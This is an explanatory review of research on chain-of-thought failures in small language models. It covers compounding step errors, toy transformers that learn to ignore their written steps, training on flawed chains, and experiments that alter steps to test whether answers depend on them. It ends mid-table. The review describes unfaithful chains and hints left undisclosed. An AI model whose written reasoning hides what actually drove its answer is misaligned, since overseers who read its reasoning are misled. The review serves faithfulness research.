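# Chain-of-thought failures in small language models: altered steps, logical errors and inconsistent answers

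## Small models, chains of thought and the ways they fail

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models, which split numbers into digits, so 15 takes up two tokens. To generate text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions come close to real text. The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use.

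A small language model has up to about 12 billion parameters (12B), few enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The 12B version of Gemma 4 needs 24 GB of memory uncompressed, at two bytes per parameter, and 7.65 GB when compressed to roughly four bits per parameter. There is no agreed size limit. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refers in its introduction to small language models with 3B parameters or fewer, but its comparison of "small reasoning models" includes models of up to 14B.

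After its first round of training, a model only continues text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. A reasoning model is then trained to write a long chain of thought ("the chain" for short), which is the set of steps a model writes before its final answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, Xu and colleagues' checker mainly scores the final answer, so a chain with bad steps can still score well if its answer is correct.

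Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is used in more than one of these categories. The Chinese company Sina Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B first on chains written by larger models and then with reinforcement learning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the models from 0.6B to 14B in Alibaba's Qwen3 family learned from the family's flagship models both to reason at length and to answer directly. A setting switches between the two modes, and for a direct answer the software inserts a blank where the chain would have gone. The same Qwen3 8B is therefore a reasoning model in one experiment and not in another, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

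Four public question sets supply many of the scores in this field.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing by the count in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).
- MMLU asks four-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and about 6.7% of its answer key is wrong, as Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, points out.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult tasks of very different kinds, among them multistep arithmetic, counting objects, recognising geometric shapes and spotting sarcasm.
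- GPQA Diamond contains 198 four-choice science questions at graduate level, which specialists wrote and checked so that outsiders could not easily guess the answers.

Random guessing scores 25% on a four-choice test and almost 0% on GSM8K, so a score of 30% is poor on the four-choice test but strong for an old model on GSM8K.

### The finding of 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way of writing the examples in a prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed a few solved problems, usually eight for arithmetic, before each test question, without retraining the models. Standard examples gave only the answer, while chain-of-thought examples showed the steps first. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard examples,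 but after examples with steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The benefit depended heavily on size. These are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K (the GPT-3 sizes are the ones Wei and colleagues presumed):

| Model | Parameters | Standard examples | Examples with steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
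| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The smaller models wrote chains of thought that Wei and colleagues called "fluent but illogical". They also saw small models repeat themselves or ramble without reaching a final answer that a program could extract. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, LaMDA 420M fell from 23.5% to 8.3% when it had to write steps. Guessing would have scored about 20%, so bad reasoning alone can hardly explain the drop, and missing answers probably account for much of it.

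Weak arithmetic also caused errors. The researchers used a calculator to solve the equations in chains of thought from UL2, which at 20B parameters is somewhat larger than a small model. This raised UL2's score on MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems, from 19.1% to 42.7%, so in many cases the model had set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong.

Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought hurt most models below 10B parameters. On GSM8K, the chains clearly failed to help, but it is less clear that they did harm. PaLM 8B lost 0.8 points, or about ten questions out of 1,319, and both its scores were close to zero. With chains, the same model improved from 26.2% to 30.5% on MAWPS, and from 55.1% to 75.2% at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. The finding is best taken as a description of how models of that period performed when given only a handful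 of examples.

### What has changed since

The size threshold was still widely accepted a year later. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023), a survey, put it at about ten billion parameters, but also described a way around it by fine-tuning small models on chains of thought, often ones that a larger model had written. This worked for step-by-step problems, but the models lost some of their ability at other tasks and still trailed large models on questions that required a lot of knowledge.

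Small models now do far better on the same test. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model, scores 81.35% on GSM8K with a standard prompt and 82.49% with a chain-of-thought prompt. PaLM 540B, with 135 times as many parameters, scored 56.9% in 2022. The choice of prompt again makes almost no difference, and GLM-4 9B even drops about a point with chain-of-thought (65.73% to 64.75%). The reason is presumably the opposite of the old one, since recent instruction-tuned models tend to write out the steps of a word problem without being asked. The chain-of-thought prompt does raise Gemma 3 4B's score from 25.80% to 73.63% on MathQA, a multiple-choice test where a model can answer with just a letter.

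The model may already have some of this ability before any special training in reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model, whose size they give as 8B, to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters. So few parameters cannot store much arithmetic, so the training probably made the model more likely to use what it had learned earlier. Training on written-out solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

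On harder problems, developers now report scores for small models that would have been surprising in 2022. VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on the 2026 problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. It scored 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, against 91.9% for Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro. Xu and colleagues suggest that skill at checkable reasoning compresses well into few parameters, whereas broad knowledge does not. Their own comparison complicates this hypothesis a little, because Qwen3.5 4B, which is only slightly larger, scored higher on GPQA Diamond (76.2%) and lower on the AIME problems (84.0%). Training evidently affects both scores even when model size is about the same.

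So small models can now benefit from a chain of thought. But all of these scores measure only final answers, and a model can get a perfect score even if its steps are wrong or had no effect on its answers.

### Four questions about one sum

Three boxes hold four pens each, and someone gives five pens away. A sound chain of thought would be 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 5 = 7 pens left.

Suppose a model writes 3 × 4 = 15, then 15 − 5 = 10, and answers 10. A step is valid if it follows from the question and the steps before it, so the multiplication is invalid but the subtraction is valid. Checking each step locates the one error, while checking only the answer shows just that something went wrong. Checking only the answer can also miss an error. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains from LaMDA 137B (a large model) that had ended in the right answer, and found one (two, by the count in their main text)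 that got there by luck. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go inside to eat, and the model has to find how many are left. It worked out that 12 swim and 12 eat, then correctly answered 12 without doing any subtraction. Wei and colleagues thought such luck was much more likely on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers.

Now suppose the model writes 3 × 4 = 15 and still answers 7. The step is just as invalid, but this time it did not make the answer wrong. The question remains in the model's input alongside the steps, so the model can get the answer from the question without using the steps. A step or a chain is load-bearing if altering it changes the answer.

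To find out whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, one has to alter the chain and not just read it, because even a model that writes 15 and answers 10 might have reached 10 some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) describes a clean way to do this. It takes a chain that led to a correct answer, say 7, alters one step (12 becomes 15, for example), deletes everything after that step and makes the model continue from there. If the model answers 10, which follows from the altered step, that is error propagation. If it answers 7 without mentioning the altered step, that is silent bypass. If it writes something like "wait, that should be 12" and recovers, the paper calls that self-correction.

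An older experiment in Wei and colleagues' paper gives indirect evidence on the same issue. LaMDA 137B solved 14.3% of GSM8K problems when it wrote the steps before the answer, but only 6.1% when it wrote them after, which is no better than the 6.5% it solved with no steps at all. Writing the steps first therefore improved the answers, but these averages don't show which steps mattered or on which questions.

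Jia and Mu claim only that their test measures how tightly the written steps constrain the answer, not that steps which constrain it accurately describe the computation inside the model. A chain that does reflect what produced the answer is usually called "faithful". Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so each study uses its own measure, and Young cites earlier work in which different measures gave different results on the same data. A claim that some model's chains are "60% faithful" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the measure is specified.

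One such measure is the hint disclosure rate. Young's experiments plant hints in prompts, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and calculate the share in which the chain acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model would normally answer 7 to a question, but answers 10 when the prompt mentions that an expert chose 10. If its chain contains only arithmetic (three boxes hold fifteen pens, and taking away five leaves 10), it has not disclosed the hint.

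A chain can easily disclose what influenced the answer without being valid, or the reverse. The chain "an expert chose 10, so the answer is 10" fully discloses the influence, but it is bad arithmetic. In another case, a hint might point to the correct answer, 7, on a question the model would otherwise have got wrong. Every step of the chain could then be valid, yet the chain could still leave out the reason the model gave 7.

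Finally, a model may answer 7 and then, asked separately, deny that fewer than 8 pens are left. This is a failure of logical consistency, the agreement between a model's answers to logically related questions. (Some authors call it "self-consistency", which is also the name of a method of voting among several sampled answers.) The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. It reports that models can answer the same question differently when the wording changes but the logic doesn't. Asking each question only once will never reveal these inconsistencies, however carefully someone checks the steps, because each chain may look fine by itself.

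Researchers can test a model's consistency without an answer key. If a model says that 7 pens are left and also denies that fewer than 8 are left, the two answers cannot both be right. But consistent answers can still be wrong. If fewer than 8 pens are actually left, a model that answers 10 and denies that fewer than 8 are left is consistent, but both answers are wrong.

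## Theory and training experiments on how faulty reasoning arises

### How errors add up

In the simplest model of error, the steps in a chain of thought are independent. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, the whole chain is correct with probability p^n. A language model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, rising to about 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

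Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to some level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that this number is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, it is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Two models that look almost equally good on short problems can therefore perform very differently on long ones.

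These figures assume that the model never corrects an error. Suppose a model with 95% accuracy per step corrects half of its errors before they affect the result. Its effective accuracy per step is 97.5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 36% to 60%. The formula also gives the chance that every step is right, but a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, either by luck or because it didn't use its steps to reach the answer.

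The other assumption is that p stays the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with only the new total. The models were Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, and Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B.

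All the models except the two 4B ones were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when the researchers tested each separately, so the difficulty was apparently in keeping track of the total while doing both.

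To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so a long history does some harm by itself. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost absent above 200B. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text in a likely way will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger size did not remove this effect, since DeepSeek-V3 (670B) and Kimi K2 (1,026B) were close to perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after one with errors.

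If a single error ruins the chain, self-conditioning does not change the chance of success, p^n, because that chance depends only on how accurate each step is when every earlier step was right. That accuracy falls as the history grows, so the formula with a constant p overestimates how often long chains succeed. Self-conditioning matters when the chain could still recover, because it makes the model less reliable after an error, when it needs to correct it.

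Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks and not just to continue text, or because they worked out each turn afresh without referring to their old answers. Cutting old turns out of the history also helped models without a reasoning mode, which gives some support to the second explanation. The planted errors were in earlier answers, not in the chain the model was currently writing, so the result doesn't tell us whether a reasoning model would resist an error earlier in its own chain.

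Telling the models to check their previous total first did not reliably fix the problem. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns but then ran out of room for text sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check.

### Why some problems need written steps

Each extra step is another chance to go wrong, but in theory writing steps also lets a model do more operations in sequence. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can combine information from many earlier tokens at once, but a result from the top of the stack cannot return to the bottom during the same pass. The model has to write the result as a token and read that token in the next pass. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do one after another before it writes something, although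 it can do a huge number in parallel.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that logic circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve, if the transformer's internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input.

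They also trained transformers on parallel and serial problems. Adding up a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division is easy to do in parallel. Repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder seems to require doing one operation after another, as does working out where five objects end up after a long series of shuffles. On these serial problems, transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while those with one needed only a few layers.

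What a transformer can compute also depends on the length of its chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the chain adds very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that transformers without a chain cannot do these things depends on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, and the constructions use a somewhat idealised transformer.

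A model therefore has to write something down for some long problems, but it may not have needed a particular chain that it wrote. The theorems are about inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays the same, and most test questions are short. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how many elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, Gemma 3 models can do in sequence between one written token and the next. The bounds are 4,490 for the 1B model, 6,206 for the 4B and 8,754 for the 12B. The question about the boxes of pens takes two arithmetic operations. An operation inside a network is much smaller than a step of reasoning, and nobody knows how many operations make up a step, but these limits clearly don't force a model to write out a two-step sum.

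A model may not have learned to do everything its architecture permits. Adding a list of numbers is a parallel problem, so in theory a transformer can do it without a chain of thought. But Sinha and colleagues found that without one, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers in one turn. A small model may therefore need to write out steps for a problem it could in theory solve without them, and the only way to find out is to test it.

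The theorems establish that some setting of the parameters would make good use of the written steps, but training may arrive at a different one. They also don't show that the text describes the model's computation, even when the model needs the tokens it writes. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that a prompt whose worked examples contain incorrect steps can still improve a model's answers, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from writing steps of any kind.

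*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a later version of the depth measure that developers can calculate from the architecture and training plan before training begins. Ordinary later training doesn't change the figure, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. Two 4B models with the same architecture would have the same depth even if one followed its written steps and the other ignored them. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of the chain of thought.

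### How a small transformer learns to skip its steps

Training can produce a model that writes reasoning steps and then ignores them. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) observed this in three-layer transformers that they trained from scratch. If the layers had the usual proportions, each model had about 0.6 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a 4B model.

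The task was arithmetic modulo 97, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. Each training example consisted of a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 (−1 becomes 96). The researchers corrupted some of the two million examples in two ways. They replaced one of the two factors in the problem with a random number, with a probability of 1%, 10%, 30% or 50%. Separately, they replaced the product in the intermediate step with a random number, at eight rates from 0.1% to 90%. The answer was always correct for the original problem.

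The model could thus learn to predict the answer by finishing the calculation in the written step, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, or by ignoring the step and working out the whole problem again, which they call skip-step reasoning. The noise determined which was more reliable. If 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps are corrupt, a model that skips the step will be right more often.

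They used two tests of faithfulness. The first counted how many of the chains where the model wrote a wrong step still ended in the right answer. The second replaced the number in the written step with a random one and checked whether the model's preferred answer stayed the same. If it usually did, the answer did not depend on that step.

Both measures were close to zero at low noise, so the models did use the step. Both rose sharply once step noise passed a threshold, which depended on how noisy the problems were. With 1% noise in the problems and 10% in the steps, the model ended up skipping the step. With 10% in both, it settled into a mixed mode in which it answered normally if the problem and the step agreed, and spread its guesses over all 97 numbers if they didn't. With 10% in the problems and 1% in the steps, it never started skipping the step.

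Perhaps more surprisingly, the models still learned to use the step when the training data had no noise. Both methods then predict the answer perfectly, so the training data favor neither. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to a preference for simple rules, since finishing the step takes one operation and redoing the problem takes two. To test this, they made the problems longer, so that skipping took more work (they also switched to modulo 29). The models then began to skip the steps only at higher noise levels.

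A single model could also change its method during training. The model with 1% and 10% noise first learned the format, then reasoned stepwise, then went through the mixed mode and finally skipped steps. Stopping training early would have produced a faithful model. The training error fell throughout, so it would not have revealed the change on its own.

Another of their experiments was meant to test whether shortcuts encourage skipping steps, using problems with a shortcut such as multiplication by zero at the end. The result is hard to interpret because the main text and the figure caption are inconsistent about which way the measure moved. Also, a final multiplication by zero gives zero whatever the intermediate step was, so even a model that followed every step would keep its answer when someone altered that step.

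Such toy models are useful because the experimenter controls everything that goes into them, and here the researchers knew the correct step and answer in every case. In an ordinary language model, skipped steps could come from the pretraining text, training to please users, or answers memorised from the internet. Without any of these influences, training on next-token prediction with somewhat unreliable steps was enough to produce chains that the model ignored.

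The toy results are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a deployed model. Nobody knows the equivalent of "step noise" in the training text of Qwen3 or Gemma 3, and a threshold measured with 97 numbers and one intermediate step has no obvious counterpart there. Deployed reasoning models have also gone through reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues left for future work. They hypothesize that long fine-tuning on written chains may make real models less faithful, but leave this for others to test. They also warn against basing policy or deployment decisions on their results without much wider testing.

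### Training on flawed chains

In those toy experiments, the corrupted steps always came with right answers. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned real small models on chains whose final answers were wrong as well. In one experiment they used Gemma 2 2B and had the 27B instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 write the chains. Some were ordinary attempts that had reached the right answer. Others were flawed on purpose, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and all of these ended in wrong answers. The researchers mixed the two kinds in different proportions and tested the resulting models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are the best accuracies during each training run, on a scale from 0 to 1:

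| Chains used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Written by humans | 0.17 |
| Written by the 27B model, right answers | 0.23 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 0.18 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 0.14 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 0.12 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 0.08 |

Chandra and colleagues describe the largest drop as 0.09, or nine percentage points, compared with training on the human-written chains. Compared with the sound chains from the same 27B model, which better isolates the effect of the flaws, the drop is 0.15, about two thirds of the accuracy. The original Gemma 2 2B solved 12% of the problems without any examples in the prompt, so training on only flawed chains made it worse. The difference between 0.17 and 0.18 is about five questions out of 500 and could easily be chance.

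Chains that the 27B model had got wrong by accident did far less damage, and a model trained only on them reached 0.19. On GSM8K, training on these chains gave slightly better results than training on chains with correct answers (0.40 against 0.38), and both beat training on human-written solutions (0.29). Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

Style seems to be part of the explanation. The small models predicted text from another model more easily than text from humans, and when the 27B model paraphrased the human solutions, Gemma 2 2B improved from 0.17 to 0.20. The other part is that a chain with a wrong answer may contain mostly good steps. The researchers read ten of the 27B model's wrong-answer chains and found only minor problems in six. Of ten chains with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these, which calculated the number of ways to choose a set of school courses,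 counted some cases twice but still reached the correct total of 9. Twenty chains is a tiny sample, but the result fits earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, cited by Chandra and colleagues, which found that models can learn from data with many isolated errors, while even a few errors that corrupt all the following steps do serious harm.

Correct answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.36 after training on successful chains and 0.16 after training on failed ones, and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.34 and 0.18. Models presumably learn less from a nearly correct solution to this puzzle, because it requires one exact sequence of operations.

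These scores also don't show whether the fine-tuned models used their steps. But the toy experiments may be relevant here. Developers commonly collect chains for distillation by keeping those with the right final answer. If many of these chains have bad steps, the student learns from unreliable steps paired with reliable answers, the same combination that taught Wang and colleagues' transformers to skip.

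### Better answers with less use of the evidence

Distillation can also weaken a student model's reliance on the material in its prompt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed VibeThinker-3B) studied this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, using questions about scientific papers. Their main student was the Qwen3 4B base model, and the teacher was a 30B Qwen3 model. The method they focused on was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities at each point. The student therefore learns from situations it actually gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes.

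To test whether the student used the paper, the researchers changed the one fact that determined the answer, and any passages that depended on it, so that the paper supported a different answer. They then counted how often a student that had answered correctly from the original paper repeated that answer, which they call evidence bypass. Unlike in silent bypass, repeating the answer here is a mistake.

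These are the results on QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing, in percent. The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper:

| Training of the 4B student | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Kept the old answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| On answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
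| On teacher's chains with right answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

Each method that improved accuracy on the original papers also made the student worse on the edited ones. Training on the teacher's chains had a larger effect than training on answers alone, so imitating reasoning did not prevent the decline. The figures in the last column come from somewhat different questions for each model, but the fall in accuracy on the edited papers does not have this problem. The change on a second dataset, PeerQA, was smaller but in the same direction.

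After on-policy distillation, the students also declined to answer less often when the researchers had deleted the necessary evidence (14.4% of cases, down from 22.0%). The share of claims in their responses that the paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%, even though their final answers improved.

The problem probably comes from the answers the student already favoured. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained student favoured each answer without seeing the paper. Distillation raised bypass by about 5 points on the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, and by about 20 points on the quarter where it was strongest. In ordinary training examples, the paper and the student's prior preference often point to the same answer, so a student can do well by relying on either. The toy transformers could similarly rely on either the problem or the written step. Xu and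 colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is about behaviour and doesn't identify the mechanism inside the model.

If that account is right, training on examples in which the two sources disagree should help, and it did. The researchers paired each question with two versions of the paper that supported different answers, and trained the student to prefer the right answer for each version. Accuracy was 51.9% on the original papers, nearly as high as before, and recovered to 42.7% on the edited ones, while the bypass rate fell to 25.9%. Showing the teacher exactly which passage contained the answer improved the results further. The student never saw this hint, but it reached 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and its bypass rate of 14.8% was lower than before any distillation.

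## Experiments that alter the written steps

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the written steps by altering one, for example changing 12 to 15 in the problem about the pens, and seeing whether the answer changes. The results depend heavily on how they do this. They can let the model write further steps after the altered one, which gives it a chance to recover, or ask for the answer at once. They can alter a chain that the model or somebody else wrote. They can count changed answers or wrong answers, or measure the loss of accuracy.

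### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and blanking out

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Most of the paper's experiments used one 175B-parameter model trained as an assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight test sets and wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences per chain.

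"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. On AQuA, an algebra test, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model had usually settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The order of the test sets was almost the same as before. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original model had correctly calculated 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. If the model had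 picked it, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had followed the mistake. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide error propagation. Some of the inserted mistakes may also not have been mistakes, since Lanham and colleagues judged only that at least 80% of them were plausible ones.

How much the answers depended on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other question set except AQuA.

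Two further experiments tested whether chains help for reasons other than their content. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, in case the exact wording carried hidden information, and accuracy hardly changed. They also replaced the chain with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more tokens to compute with. The dots did not raise accuracy. A transformer might in theory learn to use such tokens, but nobody had trained this one to do so.

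### The claim that smaller models are more faithful

Lanham and colleagues also compared models from 810M to 175B and concluded that smaller ones may be the better choice where faithful reasoning is important. To save computation, they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain, without altering any steps. They took a high figure as a sign that the chain was an afterthought. On seven of the eight test sets, the 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model did. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other model, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from writing a chain.

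*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated this comparison on public models. Llama 2, at 7B, 13B and 70B, gave the same answer more often as it got larger. Among the Pythia models, from 70M to 2.8B, the share of unchanged answers fell until about 1B and then rose. The FLAN-T5 models, from 77M to 11.3B, showed no particular trend. These results give no reason to treat 13B as a special size.

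The smallest Pythia models often gave the same answer both times because they favoured one letter whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked again without a chain, and measured how often the model chose the same letter as before. They then divided the share of unchanged answers by this figure.

The correction divides a model's unfaithfulness score by the share of questions on which it picks the same letter after the answer options are shuffled. Bentham and colleagues report that this made small models look much less unfaithful, presumably only in comparison with larger ones, since dividing by a share cannot lower a score. If a model always picks A, its score stays the same. A model that knows the answers follows the right option to its new letter, so with four options it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time and its score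 roughly quadruples. The corrected score therefore tends to rise with ability almost by construction. Bentham and colleagues found that it tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction) and doubted that it was a good measure of faithfulness.

The uncorrected score has a similar weakness. A capable model may give the same answer with and without a chain because it gets the question right both times. Researchers have to alter the chain to find out whether the model would have followed the steps.

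### Errors planted in somebody else's solution

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models, the smallest with 3B parameters, the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. The solutions were the ones supplied with the dataset. Each model worked once from the correct beginning and once from an altered one, on 100 random problems for each of five alterations:

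- An arithmetic error gives an equation the wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- A change of units keeps the result correct but expresses 240 minutes, for example, as 14,400 seconds.
- A false claim follows a correct equation and says that the author of the problem thinks the result is something else.
- Skipped steps leave a gap, after which the text reads "Therefore, the answer is:".
- Extra steps add irrelevant remarks to a correct solution.

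These are the results for the four small models of known size, as percentages of correct answers from the correct and the altered beginning:

| Model | Arithmetic error | Change of units | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 86 → 79 | 78 → 63 | 99 → 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 | 95 → 88 | 91 → 91 | 95 → 97 |
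| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 73 | 92 → 89 | 89 → 89 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 → 69 | 95 → 89 | 98 → 96 | 96 → 86 | 96 → 99 |

In Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiments, arithmetic errors caused a loss of 50–60% in the 3B and 4B models, but the two 8B models lost 35 and 29 points. The paper nevertheless summarises the loss for small models as 50–60%. GPT-4o mini lost 25 points. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, but the paper puts it at about 8B. Among the large models, Llama 4 Scout (109B) lost 5 points and Qwen3 235B lost 3.

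With only 100 problems per alteration, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The paper's marks of statistical significance don't help much, because Gemma 3 4B's 7-point loss after a false claim has one but Llama's 35-point loss after an arithmetic error doesn't.

The other four alterations are harder to interpret. Redundant steps lower scores by at most 6 points, but in the paper's example the padded text still contains the whole solution, including the answer, so the model only has to repeat it. After a change of units, an answer in seconds is marked wrong even if it equals the right number of minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution here because many of the questions do not specify a unit. Text with skipped steps can prompt a model to answer immediately. Ministral 3B did so in one problem and guessed 17 instead of 19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 (size undisclosed)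 wrote out the missing steps of another problem before answering.

The false claim resembles the hints that other experiments plant in the question, except that it appears in the solution. One problem involved someone who does 30 squats one day and adds 5 each day. After a remark that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B didn't use that equation, but it made the daily increase itself grow by 5 and answered 60 instead of 45. An alteration can thus change an answer even if the model doesn't adopt the error, so counting wrong answers alone will overstate error propagation in such cases.

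### Errors planted in the model's own solution

Jia and Mu altered chains that the models had written themselves. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which answered 11,390 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They kept the 7,691 chains that had at least three steps and a correct answer, then altered one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they used five verbal alterations: confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy or contradicting a premise. The model then continued from the altered step, producing 21,238 usable continuations.

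They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, another instruction-tuned model, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by distillation. All figures are percentages, and accuracy refers to the questions before any alteration:

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
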